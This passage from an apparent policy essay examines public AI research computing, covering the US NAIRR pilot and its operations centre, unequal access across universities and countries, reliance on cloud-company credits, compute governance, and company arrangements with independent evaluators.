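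NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the projects. Researchers at Northeastern University are building a service that lets others examine the internal computations of large language models, and a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Other teams used NAIRR to identify agricultural pests and to plan cancer treatment. NSF chose these examples as successes, so they may not be typical, but they show that AI researchers share the resource with scientists who use AI in other fields.

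The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its infrastructure. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre, which will run a single portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the award to buy or run the GPUs and other hardware behind research projects, and allows only supporting equipment. The centre's budget of $7 million a year is roughly an eighth of what the task force proposed for NAIRR's operating body.

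### Who gets to use shared computing

Opening a facility to everyone does not ensure that everyone uses it. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of NSF-supported shared systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

These universities employ many of the people who do computational research, so the 71% does not by itself prove that smaller institutions missed out. The two shares are also close, which implies that a user at a research-intensive university received only about a fifth more time than a user elsewhere. The imbalance is therefore mainly in who becomes a user. ACCESS, the current NSF programme for sharing these systems, already offers small allocations with quick approval and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Allen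 and Taufer point to other obstacles to taking part, including the time and support staff an application requires, which are scarce at colleges with heavy teaching loads. NSF's award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

Universities' own resources are also becoming more unequal. Allen and Taufer cite a 2025 survey of 57 US computing departments that award doctorates. In the latest year, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed.

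Gelles and colleagues warned that a research cloud could widen such gaps, because heavy users of compute have the most reason to apply for more. When their survey asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose computing and 148 chose technical staff. Grants would let each research group buy what it lacks. But a small college would pay retail prices for a few GPUs, and it might need the technical staff more than a large university does.

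Switzerland's national AI initiative was preparing in 2024 to offer 10,000 H100s to all Swiss universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Voltage Park's million hours equal just over four days' use of all 10,000 chips. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, Harvard 384 and the University of Texas at Austin 600. Meta announced in the same week as Princeton that it would buy 350,000.

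A shared system the size of Switzerland's could therefore give an academic who has four GPUs access to hundreds for a few weeks, enough to pretrain models with several billion parameters. It would not let universities compete with Meta. Whether 10,000 chips meet Swiss demand also depends on how many groups apply and how many other sciences share the machines.

### Do research clouds deepen dependence on their suppliers?

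NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and critics object that such companies' support ties public research more closely to the firms that already dominate AI. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued in 2021 that rising resource requirements had allowed a handful of technology firms to capture public infrastructure. On this view, a university that relies on donated computing learns a company's tools, publishes research on its models, and may hesitate to criticise it for fear of losing its support.

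In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) tested one part of this objection. They examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models, and recorded who funded each paper and whether its main model was open-weight. They then compared papers from the same field and year, adjusting for funding source, industry co-authors and length.

Papers that acknowledged credits for a company's cloud or models were 3.8 percentage points less likely to feature an open-weight model. For comparison, about 82% of papers with no identified funding featured one. The credits made no detectable difference to whether researchers used or adapted an AI model. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were 1.1 percentage points more likely to feature an open-weight model. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that the two kinds of support differ because a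 GPU can run any model that fits on it, while researchers can spend credits only on the issuing company's platform.

The finding about credits is fragile. Only 940 papers acknowledged any. The gap halves after adjusting for model size, and it shrinks to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among papers with complete information on authors' countries. Part of it is also true by definition, because someone with OpenAI credits will use OpenAI's models, and may have asked for the credits because those models suited the project. Trišović and Sivaloganathan disclose that they received OpenAI research credits and that Microsoft helped fund their work.

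Companies that offer credits present them as a constructive response to unequal access, and NSF maintains that the partnership made possible research that might otherwise have been difficult or impossible. For a group with four GPUs and no cloud budget, that is a strong reply, since the group would gain no useful independence by refusing the help. Having many suppliers also reduces each one's power. The task force had planned for federal agencies to choose the suppliers through open competitions and pay them. NAIRR has far less public money than that plan required, so it has to rely more on what companies are willing to give, and it still has no permanent authorisation in law.

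Trišović and Sivaloganathan recommend that public funders stop treating credits and hardware as interchangeable. They suggest that programmes offering credits also provide access to open-weight models or computing time on which researchers can run any model they choose.

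## Unequal computing power between countries as a question of governance

In 2019, Schwartz and his colleagues listed researchers "from emerging economies" among those shut out by costs, but gave no figures by country. Later surveys provided few such figures, and Lee and colleagues received no responses from Africa. Researchers have since learned much more about where AI chips are located than about who gets to use them.

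### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first world map of AI chips for rent. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) as of October 2023. Each provider divides its service into regions, which are clusters of data centres near a particular city, and customers have to choose a region when they rent a GPU. For every region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent, then sorted countries by the best chip available.

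| Category | Best chip for rent | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 (2023), suited to training | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | none | all others | Kenya, Nigeria, Finland, Norway |

The providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them offered GPUs. China had 27 of these GPU regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

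On this evidence, "emerging economies" is too broad a term for the claim in "Green AI". China had more GPU regions than any other country, India had A100s, and Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia had only older chips. Every low-income country was in the Compute Desert.

The same team repeated the count in 2025 with nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 AI hubs in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had each offered V100s in 2023, so either the providers had withdrawn these ageing chips or the researchers no longer counted them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that US companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

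Both counts treat a region with a few dozen GPUs as equal to one with tens of thousands. Providers keep the actual numbers secret, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could give one, though they expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type.

Newer estimates suggest they were right. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, although they hosted 64% of the hubs in 2025. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

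### What a map leaves out

A country's category can be a poor guide to the computing power available to its academics. Finland was in the Compute Desert, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. Switzerland was in the Compute South despite its plan for 10,000 H100s. The census excluded both because it covered only Nvidia chips in commercial clouds.

Researchers also do not need to live near the chips. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers can usually send training jobs to American data centres with little loss of speed, which is one reason providers concentrated their best chips there. A researcher in Nairobi can therefore train a model in Virginia if she can pay for it. Distance matters more for running a finished model, because users notice the delay.

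The five-year Amazon reservation that Khandelwal and colleagues priced costs about $1.86 an hour for each A100. At that rate, the 72 GPU-days needed to train Pythia-1B once cost about $3,200. That equals three weeks of economic output per person in Germany (roughly $55,000 a year) and more than a year and a half in Kenya (roughly $2,000 a year). National income is a crude measure of research budgets, and some providers charge less than Amazon. But cloud prices vary far less between countries than incomes do, so a cost that a German professor could cover with a grant may be more than a Kenyan professor can afford.

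Ownership has also shifted away from the public sector. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures indicate who can set prices and conditions, but not who uses the chips, since Epoch AI notes that most developers of leading models rent theirs.

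A government that attracts a data centre does not necessarily gain control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value, and for 56% among projects that reportedly involved AI. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share may be higher. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, which is rough because construction costs differ between countries. Operators must obey the laws of their home country as well as their host country, and the United States and China can both require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Liu and Turobov (2026) likewise caution, in *AI supply chain country report*, that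 neither a company's headquarters nor a site's location is enough to establish government control.

### Researchers in poorer countries

Direct evidence about researchers is thin. In *Climate And Resource Awareness is Imperative to Achieving Sustainable AI* (2025), Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues examined author affiliations at two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and found that high-income countries dominated in both 2017 and 2022. In *Only Five Percent of Africa's AI Talent Has the Compute Power It Needs* (2024), Alexander Tsado, Ahura Al and Celina Lee put Africa's share of AI research output since 2014 at under 5%, although about 18% of the world's people live there.

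Compute is only one possible reason for such gaps. Richer countries also have more doctoral programmes, and their researchers can more easily pay for conferences and get visas. The 5% in the title of Tsado and colleagues' article relates more directly to compute, but how much compute people say they need depends on the work they already have in mind, as it did for the Americans whom Gelles and colleagues surveyed. The NZ Herald reports that countries with little AI compute are running into limits in scientific work and losing talented people, but it does not say how many.

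Unreliable electricity adds a difficulty that American and European surveys hardly mention. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes fairly stable grids in North Africa and Kenya but daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa. Training Pythia-1B on four GPUs takes 18 days at best, provided the power stays on. Without backup power, a group has to save its progress often and redo any work lost in a blackout. Data centres help only if they have the right machines. Morocco has 14 data centres and Egypt has 13, but neither country appeared in the 2025 count of places that rent out AI chips.

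### What runs and what is promised

India subsidises access to GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission, which its cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. By late 2025 private cloud companies were offering some 38,000 GPUs through the mission, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. A single training run of Pythia-1B would cost about $1,300 at that price instead of $3,200. Start-ups can apply as well as academics, so universities' share of the GPU time is unclear from the total. Stanford HAI puts global capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, and even if all of India's subsidised chips were H100s, they would make up only about 0.2% of that.

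Plans for Africa were at an earlier stage. Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data centre company, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It planned to install about 3,000 at first and 12,000 within a few years. The service could keep African data on the continent, but it is commercial, so universities would still have to pay to use it.

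Shared international computing capacity is still only a proposal. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund for AI that would help countries without their own computing power. In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on some of the body's other recommendations by creating a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither of which supplies chips.

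Lehdonvirta and colleagues doubted that most government programmes were large enough to challenge the big cloud providers, and pointed out that many run on those providers' hardware. They saw LUMI as a possible exception, but it is in the European Union, so it does not narrow the divide between richer and poorer countries.

### Reasons to treat access as a public matter

Lehdonvirta and colleagues give a reason for governments to care about unequal computing power that concerns state power more than research. A shortage of equipment would not be reason enough, since plenty of scientists want instruments they can't afford. But a country that hosts training hardware can require developers to have their data and algorithms audited before training starts, while a country without any has to accept systems that others built under other rules. Richardson and colleagues' results weaken this argument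 for countries whose data centres have foreign operators, because another government may also have a claim on the machines.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue on grounds of fairness that sustainable AI includes equitable access to computing. They place Green AI among the approaches that address the climate but neglect access. This is somewhat unfair to Schwartz and colleagues, who were concerned with access as well as carbon emissions, though it fits how many researchers have since used the term. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also warn that low-carbon data centres depend on renewable electricity, which many poorer countries lack. A rule that AI research must be green could then further disadvantage countries that already lack computing power.

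Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, bases the case on freedom of science, which Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A researcher may be legally free to study any AI system and still lack the means to check companies' claims about the most important ones. Marciniak asks whether universities can still check these claims, look for dangers and build their own systems "without dependence on the firms being evaluated", but he does not infer a right to unlimited computing. He recognises that this argument has limited legal force. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so a professor without GPUs could not use it to sue a cloud company, and it does not help researchers in Kenya or Bangladesh.

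Access also affects which questions researchers study. Besiroglu and colleagues want public computing to support work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as models for neglected tropical diseases and for languages with few digital texts. Marciniak adds that universities that depend on a company's cloud may drift towards topics that suit its platform. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Besiroglu and colleagues nor Marciniak measures whether researchers who receive independent computing choose different subjects.

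Besiroglu and colleagues worry mainly that academics will be less able to scrutinize large models. When they wrote, the largest self-supervised model led by an academic team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It used less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model. If academics cannot build comparable models, they are poorly placed to examine how such models come to behave as they do, and the companies that sell the models become the main judges of them.

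### Can researchers manage with open models and rented time?

Researchers can do a good deal of work with models that others have released. After Google released BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Those researchers could study an influential model without having to pretrain one. Small open models have also become much better. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

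The publication of model parameters weakens the claim that researchers without large machines are shut out of AI, and for poorer countries it is probably the most helpful development of the past few years. But a group can study only what someone chooses to publish. With a model's parameters, it can test how the model behaves and examine its internals. To find out whether some behaviour came from the training data or the order of training, it usually has to train models itself, and many developers do not release their data. Open models also tend to work best in the languages most common online, and improving them in other languages takes computing as well as data.

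### Would wider access be dangerous?

Computing power can also serve as a point of control, and giving more people very large amounts of it might let more of them build dangerous systems. In *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss how governments could use compute to see who is developing powerful AI and to restrict malicious uses. They also list allocating compute to beneficial work among its uses, and they do not argue against research clouds. They warn that badly designed controls could centralise power. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, they recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls.

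Most academic requests for computing power are far too small to cause concern. If Voltage Park's donation were divided equally, each NAIRR project would get 52 GPU-days, which is not enough to train anything close to a leading model. A whole national facility, however, could train one. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which a facility with 10,000 H100s could supply in a little over four months. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe as comparable, took about 2.8 million hours on a related chip, which would be less than two weeks on a facility of that size.

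The risk depends on how a facility divides its computing time among projects. A public programme that reviews applications can refuse a request for 10,000 chips, or attach conditions to it, without restricting hundreds of small projects. Refusing the small projects would add little safety, because anyone who wants to misuse AI can adapt an existing open-weight model with far less computing power.

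### Scrutiny from the inside

Companies can also give outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

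A research cloud could give a university 10,000 GPUs, but the university still could not examine the strongest systems if companies kept the parameters secret, or read those companies' internal records. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended controlled access and outside audits alongside public computing.

It falls short of Marciniak's standard as a replacement for public computing because the evaluators need the company's permission to look. The evaluators are also very few, all from organisations based in the United States or Britain, and they have to focus on the risks that seem most urgent there. A doctor in Dhaka who wants to know how reliably a model answers medical questions in Bengali is unlikely to get an answer from them. She could test the model herself with ordinary paid access, or test an open-weight model on a few GPUs.
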